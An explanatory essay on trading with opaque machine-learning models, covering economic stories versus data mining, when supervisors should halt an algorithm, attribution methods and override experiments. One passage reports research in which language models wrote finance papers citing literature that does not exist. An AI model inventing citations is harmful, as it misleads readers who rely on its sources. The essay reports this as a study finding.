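New data can show whether a model's forecasts beat chance, but some firms get that data much faster than others. It takes about 2,500 trades to distinguish a forecast that is right 52% of the time from chance. A high-speed trading firm might make that many in a day, while a strategy that trades once a month would need 208 years. Slower funds can shorten the wait by trading many shares at once, but they still have far less evidence per model, and so more reason to want an explanation. Speed doesn't guarantee success. A software developer who had worked at a high-speed firm in Chicago told the interviewers that colleagues there had tried to recreate machine-learning strategies that made money elsewhere. The copies seldom worked, and the results looked "very random" to the developer.

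### The case for trading without an explanation

Man Group, a large London hedge fund firm, has both refused to trade on models it couldn't explain and traded on them. Around 2012 its AHL unit built a system that found profitable strategies in simulations, but the engineers couldn't explain its trades. Man normally moves its most promising ideas into live trading within weeks, but it kept this system in testing. According to Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017), Luke Ellis, then on the executive committee and later chief executive, thought big clients would never accept "I can't tell you why" when the firm inevitably lost some of their money.

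In 2014 a portfolio manager, Nick Granger, let an AI system trade a small amount of money from a portfolio he ran, then increased the amount each time it made a profit. By 2015 artificial intelligence produced about half the profits of AHL Dimension, one of Man Group's biggest funds, though it controlled only a small proportion of the fund's assets.

The system was still opaque, but Granger had limited how much the firm could lose and collected live results, which are better evidence than a backtest because researchers can't go back and adjust the model to fit them. Man also capped the system's exposure, had people examine unusual trades before they went to market, and built an "autopsy tool" for studying decisions afterwards, but Ellis still called using the system a leap of faith.

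The success of funds that use AI is real but easy to overrate. AHL Dimension gained almost 15% in the three years to June 2017, nearly double the industry average, but over a longer period an index of 12 investment pools that used AI had failed to beat the S&P 500. In *Quants ‘running into walls’ with AI interpretability*, a report on a 2019 conference, Joseph Simonian of Natixis Investment Managers observed that firms that tried and failed are mostly missing from the record because nobody opens a fund based on a failed effort.

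The best argument for accepting such models is that firms that demand explanations discard the most valuable patterns. Dario Villani, who had started a machine-learning hedge fund, argued that the technology's advantage was finding patterns that people could not know intuitively. If people can easily think of a reason for a pattern, rivals have probably thought of it too and traded much of the profit away.

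Many of these patterns also combine several signals. In *Quant hedge fund of the year*, Matthew Sargaison of Man AHL gives the example of a 2% fall in the market. After six months of rising prices, it may be a chance to buy, but after six flat and noisy months it may be the start of something worse. Combining two signals is simple, but Sargaison says the interactions between five or six are much harder to explain, and that this is where machine learning becomes useful.

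AQR, an American firm whose founders built it on strategies with an economic rationale, has moved a long way towards this view. In 2017 its co-founder Cliff Asness said that machine learning worried him. Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz, all affiliated with AQR, emphasised the importance of economic theory in *Can Machines “Learn” Finance?* (2020). Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025) reported that by April 2025 machine learning produced about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR's flagship multi-strategy fund. That year Asness admitted that the firm was trading on patterns its researchers sometimes could not explain.

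In ISN's *Cliff Asness*, an interview from around 2024, Asness recalled that, to avoid overfitting, AQR used to disbelieve a pattern, or believe it much less, if it had no economic or common-sense story. The firm still gives the story the most weight, but less than before. He said that if you could intuitively understand everything machine learning found, "you wouldn't need it".

Position size is a large part of the argument. In *Surviving the Meme Stock Bubble*, a conversation with Asness, O'Shaughnessy recalls that around 2004 his model started buying tiny steel makers. He went along with it, though it made no sense to him. About seven months later he read in a magazine how fast China was building, and the purchases made sense. Asness replies that a fund with few holdings has to look hard at something like that. AQR holds about a thousand stocks and has sold about a thousand others short,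 so any one unexplained position is tiny. The steel story also turned out well, and investors seldom tell stories about unexplained trades that turned out badly.

A fund that takes small positions on many unrelated signals can make money steadily even if half of them are worthless. Suppose it divides its money equally among 100 such signals. Half are real and earn 4% a year on average, the other half are worthless, and nobody knows which are which. Each signal's return varies by about 10 percentage points a year. If the fund bet everything on one signal picked at random, it would expect to earn 2%, give or take 10 points. If it holds all 100, it still expects 2%, but give or take only one point, because most of the luck cancels out.

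This is the reasoning in a column by Advisor Perspectives (2025), which presents a useless indicator as harmless noise that a firm can shrink or diversify away. But worthless signals cost money to trade. If trading costs take 1% a year from every signal and only a quarter of the signals are real, the fund earns nothing. Diversification also requires the signals to be unrelated. With a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, the fund's annual variation would be about 5.5 points instead of one. When many funds have to sell at once, as in August 2007, positions that had seemed unrelated can lose money together.

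A firm that uses an opaque model will find it harder to tell whether the model's signals are unrelated to the rest of its portfolio. In 2024, Bryan Kelly, AQR's head of machine learning, and two academics published a paper on a strategy for trading the US stock market. Their model had more than 10,000 parameters, learned from only one year of data at a time, and still beat buying and holding shares. Kelly argues that traditional models are too simple and miss real patterns, and that a sufficiently complex model learns not to overfit too much. Lee (2025) reported that at least six papers had challenged the findings. Stefan Nagel, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, concluded that the model was mechanically copying whatever had worked recently, an old strategy called momentum, and that this had worked by luck. Kelly has written a defence. If Nagel is right, a firm that already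 used momentum could add such a model and believe it had diversified when it had increased its bet on momentum.

### How much is an economic story worth?

The most direct test is *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022). It compares about 200 patterns that finance journals had published as predictors of share returns with ratios that a computer selected without any theory. The computer built 29,000 ratios from company accounts and kept those that had predicted returns well over the same periods as the published patterns. After those periods, the published patterns earned 53% of their original returns, and the computer-selected ratios earned 51%.

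Rigorous theory did not help either. Patterns that the original papers explained as a reward for taking risk did no better than comparable patterns found by data mining, and if anything did slightly worse. Mining only data from before 1981 also turned up several themes that academics later became known for, such as the poor returns of companies that invest heavily.

This is strong evidence against treating a published explanation as a guarantee. It also shows that a search through data can do better than in the example of 1,000 worthless strategies, since many of the accounting ratios evidently reflected real patterns. But it is weak evidence about neural networks, because anyone can read a ratio of two lines in a company's accounts. The mined patterns lacked an economic explanation but were not hard to interpret, so a firm could still catch an obvious absurdity among them more easily than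 in a deep network.

One reason stories add so little may be that they are easy to invent. In *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026) mined more than 30,000 possible signals from accounting data, kept the 95 that passed a demanding set of tests, and had language models write complete academic papers about them. The working-paper version describes three papers for each signal, each with a different theory of why the signal should predict returns. Some of the citations were to literature that didn't exist. The whole run took about 12 hours, according to Penn State, Velikov's university. Novy-Marx and Velikov warn that AI could "industrialize" the practice of inventing a hypothesis once the results are known.

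Suppose 20 of a firm's 1,000 strategies are real, and its test passes half of those and 1% of the other 980. Ten real strategies and about ten worthless ones pass. A committee then rejects any strategy without a convincing story. If it finds a story for nine of the ten real strategies and six of the ten worthless ones, the share of real strategies rises from 50% to 60%, a modest improvement. If a language model can write a convincing story for all twenty, the committee rejects none of them and the share stays at 50%.

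An economic explanation helps more if researchers write it before the test, because it then limits how many ideas the firm tests. A team that tests 50 reasoned ideas, all of them wrong, should expect an average of half a false success rather than ten. Man Numeric, Man Group's quantitative equity arm, applies this rule to AlphaGPT, a system of language-model agents that proposes signals, writes the code and runs the backtests. In AI Street's *Inside Man Group’s AlphaGPT*, the portfolio manager Ziang Fang explains that the system must state its hypothesis and economic rationale first, and can't reverse a signal once the results are in. In July 2026 Man's chief technology officer, Gary Collier, said 15 or 20 AI-devised models had passed a human investment committee. A year earlier Hedgeweek had reported several dozen approved signals, but the two counts may use different units.

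Agents can write a thousand hypotheses almost as easily as fifty. If all thousand are wrong, about ten will still pass at the 1% level, each with a rationale written before its test. Fang lists multiple testing among the problems the team ran into. A firm can address this by counting every test and tightening the threshold to match. With 1,000 tests, it could require a result that luck would produce only 0.001% of the time, which cuts the expected number of false successes from ten to 0.01. The stricter threshold would also reject many real but weak patterns. The human committee is a further check, provided its members think for themselves. In October 2026 Man's investment chief, Greg Bond, warned of "cognitive surrender", meaning staff coming to depend too much on AI output, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*.

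Man now describes its trading quite differently from how Ellis did in 2017. In *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*, a podcast transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Collier said that all its trading decisions were "ultimately explainable", and contrasted them with the inscrutable networks of high-frequency firms. AlphaGPT makes trading decisions easier to explain because it produces rules in code that people can read line by line. The language model that generated a rule is opaque, but it doesn't have to be running when the rule trades.

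BlackRock's message has changed too. Its head of wealth for Australasia, Chantal Giles, declared the "black box" of quantitative investing dead in Capital Brief's *AI is killing the 'black box' quant fund, BlackRock's Chantal Giles says*, saying the firm can now give all the reasons a stock is in a portfolio. That would answer a client's question about a holding, but it would not establish that those reasons will keep predicting returns.

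Others still refuse to trade on models they cannot explain. Martin Lueck, who co-founded AHL and later Aspect Capital, told the Financial Times in 2026 that he would not put his name to positions if he had "no idea" why the model took them. *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI* reports that he nonetheless found Asness persuasive. Lueck left Man Group in 1995 partly to tell investors more about what drove the models.

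Investors may be the main reason firms with similar skills reach different decisions. Asness conceded that unexplained trades had been easier to defend because AQR was doing well, and that they would probably be harder to defend in a bad period. Clients who don't understand a loss may withdraw their money, and the fund must then sell at low prices even if its model is sound. An explanation can prevent these withdrawals even if it doesn't improve the model's forecasts. Medallion had little need to explain its trades, since nearly all its money belonged to the firm's staff.

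## How can a supervisor tell a fault from a sound decision that looks strange?

Supervisors rarely have time to find out why a learned algorithm sent a strange order, so they have to decide whether a fault is likely enough to justify stopping the algorithm. That depends on the probability of a fault, the cost of stopping a sound algorithm, and the cost of letting a faulty one run. A supervisor can roughly estimate all three without understanding the model.

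### When stopping pays

Let the probability of a fault be p. If the supervisor stops a sound algorithm, the firm loses C, which includes the profit it gives up and the cost of closing and reopening positions. If the supervisor leaves a faulty algorithm running, the firm loses L, which includes only losses that stopping now would avoid, not money already lost.

The expected cost of stopping is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of carrying on is p × L. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

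p > C / (C + L)

The supervisor should estimate the probability of a fault, then either stop the algorithm or let it run, whichever has the lower expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this principle for programs that sort cases into classes. If a missed fault and an unnecessary stop cost the same, the supervisor should stop the algorithm once a fault is more likely than not. If a missed fault costs 99 times as much, the supervisor should stop it whenever the chance of a fault is above 1%, and most of the stops will turn out to have been unnecessary.

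L depends partly on the firm's limits. Suppose a day's halt costs $20,000 and a fault could lose $1 million before automatic limits stopped it. The supervisor should then halt the algorithm once the chance of a fault reaches 2%. If tighter limits cap the loss at $100,000, the threshold rises to about 17%, so the supervisor can leave a strange but possibly sound algorithm running for longer. The rule also assumes that every dollar lost matters equally, which is wrong for a firm that one large loss could bankrupt, such as a fund trading with borrowed money in August 2007. Such a firm should set L higher than the cash at stake.

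Estimating p is harder because faults are rare. Suppose a firm runs 200 algorithms for 250 trading days, or 50,000 algorithm-days. If faults occur on one algorithm-day in 500, 100 are faulty. An alarm that catches 90% of faults sounds on 90 of those. If it also sounds on 2% of the 49,900 normal algorithm-days, it adds 998 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,088 alarms are real, or about 8%. There are about 11 false alarms for every real one, so stopping at each alarm is worthwhile only if L is more than about 11 times C.

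Most people would guess that far more than 8% of alarms are real when the alarm catches 90% of faults. Axelsson (1999) did the same arithmetic for software that detects computer break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The example assumed a small network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of them produced by intruders. Even if the software caught every intrusion and gave a false alarm on only one record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about them.

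The false alarm rate therefore matters much more than the detection rate. If the trading firm improves its alarm to catch every fault, the share of alarms that are real rises only from 8% to 9%. If it instead cuts false alarms from 2% of normal days to 0.2%, the share rises to 47%.

The supervisor can also wait for a second signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. In the trading example, if a second alarm has the same error rates as the first and its errors are unrelated, the probability of a fault rises from 8% after one alarm to 80% after both. But alarms are often related. A burst of news can trigger warnings about order rates, position sizes and losses all at once, and the three together may be little stronger evidence of a fault than one. A fault also keeps costing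 money while the supervisor waits.

If halving the algorithm's positions halves both C and L, the threshold doesn't change, so a supervisor with good reason to halve them has equally good reason to stop altogether. Halving makes more sense if it gives the supervisor time to investigate, or if selling everything at once would be disproportionately expensive, as it often is because large sales push the price down further than small ones.

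### Why losses say little

A run of losses is a reason to suspect a fault, but sound strategies also lose money often. How often depends on the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's expected annual return (above what cash would earn) divided by its annual volatility. Few funds sustain a ratio of 2. At that ratio, a strategy's expected monthly gain is 2/12 = 0.17 times its annual volatility, and the standard deviation of its monthly returns is 1/√12 = 0.29 times its annual volatility. The expected gain is thus only 0.58 standard deviations above zero. If returns are normally distributed, the strategy loses money in about 28% of months, or three or four months a year.

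Now suppose a supervisor wants to know whether such a strategy has become worthless, with a true expected return of zero. The supervisor accepts a 5% chance of condemning a sound strategy and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of catching a worthless one. The time this takes, in years, is

((1.64 + 0.84) / Sharpe ratio)²

where 1.64 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

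| Sharpe ratio of the sound strategy | Months in which it loses money | Time needed to tell it from a worthless one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 25 years |
| 1 | 39% | 6 years |
| 2 | 28% | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 0.2% | 16 trading days |

Only strategies that make a great many small trades, such as those of high-speed firms, come close to a ratio of ten. A slow fund will usually change its model or lose its investors long before its losses can show whether the model is faulty. At the stricter standard of 99.9% confidence, the wait is even longer, and *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) puts it at 43 years for a ratio of 0.5.

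A fault that makes a strategy lose money steadily shows up sooner than one that only makes it worthless, because a larger gap between the old ratio and the new one takes less time to detect. With the same error rates, a fall from 2 to −2 takes under five months to detect. A fall from 2 to 1 takes about six years, even though it halves the firm's expected profit.

Managers also watch the drawdown, which is the fall from a strategy's highest value so far. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, calculated how long and how deep a drawdown has to be before it becomes suspicious. All three worked at Capital Fund Management, a Paris hedge fund firm. They looked for the length and depth that a sound strategy would exceed only 5% of the time, and found that two simple formulas fit well over ten years of trading:

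length = 2.14 / (Sharpe ratio)² years

depth = 1.5 / Sharpe ratio × annual volatility

For a ratio of 2, the limits are about six months and a loss of three-quarters of a year's volatility, or 7.5% if annual volatility is 10%. For a ratio of 0.5, Rej and colleagues found a 5% chance that the drawdown would have lasted seven years or more. They believe both managers and investors underestimate how bad a normal drawdown can be.

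A drawdown beyond these limits may be bad luck or a sign that the manager overestimated the ratio, and the test can't distinguish the two. Large losses are also more common in real markets than a normal distribution implies, and they can come in clusters, so sound strategies have worse drawdowns than the formulas predict. Rej and colleagues would still use the limits because they prefer to err on the side of caution. The 5% also applies to a single check on one date, so a supervisor who checks every day for ten years is much more likely to see a sound strategy cross the limit at some point.

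Drawdowns are even harder to interpret because faults are rare. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list five common errors in judging strategies, including confusing a p-value with the probability that a strategy works. A supervisor can just as easily misuse a p-value to conclude that a strategy has stopped working. If only 5% of sound strategies suffer a drawdown as bad as this one, a fault may seem 95% likely. But if one strategy in 100 has stopped working, and half of those are in such a drawdown, the probability that a strategy in that drawdown has a fault is only about 9%.

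Even a sudden, enormous loss can mislead, as the rebound of August 2007 showed.

### Better signs of a fault

The most useful signs of a fault are those that almost never appear when the algorithm is sound. The clearest is corrupt input data, such as a price of zero, a quote with an old time stamp or a data feed that keeps repeating the same numbers. Such data will distort even the best model's decisions, and supervisors can detect all of these errors with automatic checks, without knowing how the model works.

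A replay tests the software by feeding the inputs that the live algorithm received into a separate copy of the same model and comparing the orders. If the orders differ, something is wrong with the code, the computer or the version of the model that is running. The firm has to save the exact inputs, the model's weights at that moment and any random numbers the program used. A replay can't expose corrupt data, because the copy will produce the same faulty orders from the same bad price, so a supervisor also needs to check the data separately.

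An order rate outside the range in which the firm tested the algorithm is a warning sign. The head of risk at the clearing bank that Hansen and Borch studied gave the example of a client who normally trades once a second, or once every fifteen minutes, and suddenly makes ten thousand trades in one second. The bank doesn't know its clients' strategies, but it can still see that this is suspicious. A rate just outside the tested range is a weaker sign, since a busy market can cause it.

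These checks can greatly improve on the alarm that was right 8% of the time. Suppose 60% of faults come from bad data or broken software, an input check and a replay together catch all of these, and the checks wrongly fail on one sound day in 1,000. Of the 90 true alarms, 54 fail the checks, and so does about one of the 998 false alarms. A failed check therefore means a fault about 98% of the time. If both checks pass, the probability of a fault drops to 3.5%, and stopping is worthwhile only if L is more than about 28 times C. The remaining faults are in the model itself or in its fit to the market, and are much harder to find.

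A supervisor can check whether today's data resemble the data used to fit the model. The simplest check compares each input with its historical range. This catches a volatility reading twice as high as any before, but it misses unusual combinations of inputs. For example, a large surplus of buyers and a sharp fall in price may each be common in the historical data but never occur together.

Deza, Travers and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems*, showed that range checks can miss both damaging and unusual inputs. They built a system that traded eight large American stocks using a neural network, market prices and Twitter posts. They searched for small changes to the inputs that would push its forecasts in a chosen direction while keeping every input within its historical range. In one test, these changes cut returns from 21.3% to 7.7%. Because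 they searched for bad cases deliberately, the result doesn't show how often such cases occur naturally.

Deza and colleagues also found that wrong forecasts don't always lead to losses. If a program buys whenever its forecast return is positive, an error that cuts the forecast from 4% to 2% doesn't change its decision to buy. A supervisor who monitors only the forecasts will get alarms about errors that don't affect the firm's orders.

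Some faults don't show up in a model's inputs. For example, a model may have learned that prices rise when buyers outnumber sellers. If other firms start trading against that pattern, prices may begin to fall even though the order book looks the same as before. Researchers call it concept shift when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs do not.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proved a limit on what a monitor can do if it sees only the inputs and numbers calculated from them. Its accuracy, averaged over normal and changed conditions, can be at most

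½ × (1 + δ)

where δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the distribution of the inputs has moved. If the inputs haven't moved, δ is 0 and the monitor does no better than a coin toss. The limit covers a model's own estimates of its uncertainty, and also disagreement between two models, since both come from the inputs. The general idea was already familiar in machine learning, as Sanderink acknowledges. To detect a pure concept shift, a monitor has to look at outcomes.

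Sanderink compared several alarms in a simulation covering 2016 to 2025, using a model that ranked up to 100 American stocks with exposure to AI by their expected returns over the next 20 trading days. Each alarm's score was the chance that it would give a higher reading on a randomly chosen bad day than on a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5. An alarm that pooled the model's uncertainty about individual stocks scored about 0.55. A rule based on the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. An index that relied mainly on the accuracy of the model's recent rankings scored 0.72.

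The accuracy index was slow because it takes 20 days to find out whether a 20-day forecast was right. Scoring the forecasts on partial results brought the warning forward by a median of 25 trading days. A high-speed firm has a much shorter delay because its forecasts cover the next second.

Although the index was the better alarm, acting on it did more harm than good. The rule kept the strategy out of the market on 47% of days. Together with a cap on the most uncertain positions, it reduced the simulated Sharpe ratio from 2.73 to 1.88 and the worst loss in a crisis only from 7.4% to 6.7%. In terms of the stopping rule, C was too high for the losses avoided. This is one simulated strategy, and its ranking model missed its accuracy target in the final 14 months, so other firms might get different results.

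An alarm that does no better than random halts only makes the firm trade less, so a firm can test an alarm by comparing it with chance. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) uses this approach for rules that decide which new strategies a firm should adopt. Judging the rules by their real returns was impractical because one comparison of portfolios would have required about 37 years of data, so the study planted known effects in the data and compared each rule with a random choice that accepted the same proportion of strategies. To test an alarm in the same way, a firm could plant known faults in a simulator and compare the alarm's halts with the same number of halts on random days.

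### How attribution, surrogates and counterfactuals work

If the data and software pass their checks, the supervisor may want to know which inputs led to the order. The most common attribution method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model with two inputs, order book imbalance and a news score, decides how many hundreds of shares to buy. Its output is 0 with neither input, 2 with imbalance alone, 1 with news alone and 7 with both. Adding imbalance first raises the output from 0 to 2, and adding news then raises it to 7, so imbalance gets credit for 2 and news for 5. In the opposite order, news gets 1 and imbalance gets 6. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

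imbalance: (2 + 6) / 2 = 4

news: (5 + 1) / 2 = 3

The attributions add up to 7, but they don't show how the inputs combine. The two inputs contribute a total of only 3 when each acts alone, and the other 4 appears only when both are present. A different model that always added 4 for imbalance and 3 for news would get the same attributions. If the supervisor switched off the news input, that second model would still buy 400 shares, but the real one would buy only 200. Attribution is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when someone disables a signal.

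Software can also calculate a value for each pair of inputs, which would reveal the combination here. But a model with many inputs may combine three or more at a time. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of inputs, and 100 inputs have about 10³⁰ subsets, so for most large models the software has to estimate the values.

Removing an input is also complicated, because most models need a number for every input. The software usually fills the gap with values from other days. When inputs are correlated, this can create impossible markets, such as one where a price has jumped over the last ten seconds but not over the last eleven. Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026), in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, cite earlier research that found attributions can mislead when software ignores such correlations, and warn that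 trading signals are often strongly related.

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates an opaque one. LIME, a popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of the inputs, runs the opaque model on each and fits a weighted sum to the results. The answer depends on how far the copies stray from the original. The three-weight model from earlier shows why:

score = 0.8 × imbalance + 0.05 × trend − 0.3 × imbalance × trend

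When the order went out, the trend was 2. A surrogate fitted close to that point gives imbalance a weight of 0.8 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.2. One fitted over a broad range of days on which the trend averages zero gives it a weight of about 0.8. Both are accurate summaries, but a supervisor who saw only the second would think imbalance mattered four times as much to this order as it did. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) cites research that found this sensitivity in practice. It also cites attacks that made both LIME and SHAP (the standard software for Shapley values) produce arbitrary explanations.

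A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. *Explainable AI in Finance* (Wilson, 2025), a report for the CFA Institute, gives the example of a loan that the bank would have approved if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. In the three-weight model, imbalance was 0.5 and the price had risen by 0.02%, so the program bought. If the price had risen by 0.04%, the score would have been zero and the program would have held no shares. The score would also have been zero with the same trend and an imbalance of −0.5.

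Anyone with a copy of the model can check a counterfactual by running it. Counterfactuals can also expose odd behaviour. Here, a faster rise in price would have made the program less likely to buy, which a trader may recognise as a bet that sharp rises tend to reverse. But most decisions have many counterfactuals, and a supervisor given a list of them may still not know which one matters.

### Why an explained order can still be wrong

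An explanation describes how the model reached its output, but the output can still be wrong. Suppose another trader places orders that falsely suggest buyers greatly outnumber sellers. The algorithm buys, and the attribution correctly shows that order book imbalance was the main factor. The supervisor sees a sensible reason for the purchase and leaves the algorithm running, although the extra buyers don't exist. An overfitted model's attributions can look just as clear, because the software divides the output among the inputs whether the model has learned a real pattern or a coincidence.

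Explanations are more useful for deciding where to look for a fault. If an input that normally accounts for 2% of the output suddenly accounts for 80%, the supervisor should check that input's data first. The attribution can be imperfect as long as it is consistent enough from day to day for a large change to stand out.

It is harder to tell whether an explanation is accurate. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly represents the model's behaviour, but they test this in different ways. In the two-input example, the shares of 4 and 3 pass one test because they add up to the output. They fail another because removing news reduces the output by 5, not by its share of 3. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that faithfulness is only partly defined until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to claim. The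 removal test matters most to a supervisor who is about to disable a signal.

Results also vary from one model to another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured how well an explanation's ranking of inputs by importance matched the model's behaviour, on a scale where random attributions score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. On models of Californian house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. On models of wine quality, both scored about 0.3. Neither dataset involves trading, but a firm can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on the next. Wilson says there is no standard benchmark for the quality of explanations, and that different methods can explain the same decision differently. A firm can therefore choose whichever explanation looks best.

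In the most relevant recent test on trading models, Liang and colleagues studied a neural network and a set of decision trees that used statistical arbitrage (betting that the prices of related shares will return to their usual relationship) in a simulation from 2006 to 2024. They traced each input's effect beyond the models' outputs to the portfolio's Sharpe ratio after trading costs. An input could strongly affect the size of positions and still reduce profit. Some short-term signals had little influence on positions but caused so much trading that the costs outweighed the gains.

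Only about 10% of the yearly attributions to the Sharpe ratio were statistically significant at the 5% level. About 5% would look significant by chance alone, so perhaps half of the significant ones were luck. A supervisor who acted on one input's figure for a single year would mostly be acting on noise.

Averaged over time, though, the attributions were useful. Liang and colleagues used past attributions to strengthen inputs that had helped and weaken those that had hurt, without refitting the models. The neural network's Sharpe ratio after costs rose from 0.58 to 0.83, mainly because it traded about half as much. The decision-tree model improved from 0.62 to 0.76 when the adjustments drew on attributions from both models. This is good evidence that attribution can guide slow, systematic changes to a trading model. The study did not test whether attribution can help someone diagnose a single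 strange order.

Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, studied how people in a trading firm tried to explain the predictions of their own deep neural network. The firm appears to have been a high-frequency trader, judging by Tung's summary in *Comprehending machine learning explainability*. Borch and Min found that the effort involved interacting with the machine in a way that was partly anthropomorphic (treating the machine in human terms) and partly technomorphic (the reverse). They compare this interaction to companionship between people and animals.

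The comparison suggests that people who work with a model every day may learn how it usually behaves, much as a dog's owner can often predict what the dog will do without knowing anything about its brain. Attribution software doesn't provide this kind of understanding, which could help people notice when the model behaves unusually. But familiarity comes from conditions people have already seen, so it is least reliable in a crisis. A qualitative study of one firm also can't establish how often such judgments are right.

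A firm could measure this kind of understanding by asking staff to predict what the algorithm will do in new situations, with and without an explanation of its past orders. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applied a similar test to advanced language models in seven domains and found that the models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behaviour. Such explanations may therefore help customers who ask a trading agent why it bought a share, but a fluent one may also make them trust a bad trade. An algorithm can also be predictable but unsound, as when a supervisor knows exactly when an overfitted model will buy and the model still loses money.

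## Do people improve results when they can intervene?

The value of an override is the actual result minus the result of the shadow run, in which nobody intervened. Suppose a portfolio falls from $100 million to $90 million, and the supervisor halves its exposure by moving $45 million into cash. If prices then recover fully, the portfolio reaches $95 million instead of the $100 million it would have reached without the override, so the override cost $5 million. If prices instead fall another 10%, the portfolio ends at $85.5 million instead of $81 million, so the override saved $4.5 million.

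If these were the only two possible outcomes, the override would pay on average when the chance of a further fall was above 5 / 9.5, or about 53%. The supervisor therefore needs a reason to expect prices to keep falling, and the $10 million already lost isn't one by itself.

The calculation is harder in practice. The firm has to choose an end date in advance, because an override that has saved money by Friday may have cost money by the end of the month. The firm's own sale of $45 million may also push prices down, and the shadow run then values the untouched portfolio at those lower prices, which makes the override look better than it was. The firm also has to account for risk, because an override that doubles a profitable position will beat the shadow run but takes twice the risk.

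### An experiment with robots that people could halt

In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people can halt a trading algorithm in a laboratory market. In each session, eight students (nine in one case) received cash and shares worth 250 experimental dollars in total and traded for 15 periods. At the end of each period, every share paid a dividend of 0, 25, 50 or 125 cents with equal probability, or 50 cents on average. The shares were worthless after the last dividend, so their true value was easy to work out. It started at $7.50 per share and fell by 50 cents each period. Even so, prices in markets of this design regularly rise far above the true value and then collapse.

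The experiment had 137 student participants in 17 sessions. In four sessions, they could trade only by hand. In seven, they could also launch robots, and halt or replace them at will. In three, any robot they launched ran until the end of the period. The last three kept that rule and added a penalty for taking too long to launch a robot. Students with robots could still trade by hand.

The robots were simple hand-coded algorithms. A "maker" robot kept an order in the market to buy or sell at a price the student had chosen. A "taker" robot waited until someone else offered that price or better, then accepted.

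Robots did not bring prices closer to true value, whether or not students could halt them. The average gap between price and true value was $1.79 in the manual sessions, $1.72 where students could halt their robots, $2.09 where they could not, and $1.61 where they also faced the penalty. None of these differences is statistically significant, but two of the groups had only three sessions each, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

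The spread between the best buying and selling prices was wider with robots until about the tenth period, but it did not differ clearly among the three robot designs. Sudden price moves were common in the first period of robot sessions. Asparouhova and colleagues attribute them to students launching robots with incompatible prices, then stopping them and trying others. In one session, students launched 35 robots in the first period, although only five were running at any moment. Over the whole experiment, only the sessions with the penalty had significantly more sudden moves than the manual sessions. Sudden falls were less likely in trades involving a manual order.

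Students who could halt their robots did so often. An average period had 11.2 launches and 9.4 halts. They seldom switched to a different robot afterwards. Halts were somewhat more frequent after periods when prices were far from true value, but the evidence for this is weak.

The experiment can't show whether halting is profitable on average, because the dividends fix the total that participants earn and one student's trading gain is another's loss. It can only compare students with one another. Students earned more if they launched more robots, but less if they left a larger share of their orders to robots. Combining robots with manual trading therefore seems to have worked best, but the statistical model explained only about 9% of the variation in earnings. Asparouhova and colleagues acknowledge that students who were good at choosing robots may simply have been good at trading by hand.

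The robots were also completely transparent, because each student had chosen their robot's rule and price and knew exactly why it traded. Students halted a robot when they changed their minds about the market, whereas the supervisor of a learned algorithm may be unsure what it is doing. The results are therefore evidence about starting and stopping algorithms, but provide little evidence about judging an opaque one.

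### Why people overrule good advice

In 2015 the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, a tendency they called algorithm aversion. In 2018 they found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Other researchers have found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer automated advice to human advice.

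*Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2021) tested whether the right to override an algorithm makes people more willing to use it, and how that right affects their results. Over three weeks, 409 students in Pisa traded three simulated shares, with a new round every eight hours. A share that had been rising was likely to keep rising for a while, so the best strategy was to keep recent winners and sell recent losers. Many investors do the reverse, which economists call the disposition effect.

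In one of the first two weeks, an algorithm controlled every second round. For some students it blocked trading, and for others it calculated the probability that each share was in a rising phase and traded accordingly. About half the students could override the algorithm.

Gaudeul and Giannetti found that students who could override a trading algorithm kept most of its benefit. They scored each student by subtracting the proportion of losing positions sold from the proportion of winning positions sold. The best strategy scores about −0.5. Students who had to accept the algorithm's decisions averaged 0.09 in their first week, when they traded alone, and −0.39 with its help. Those who could override it averaged 0.14 and −0.24.

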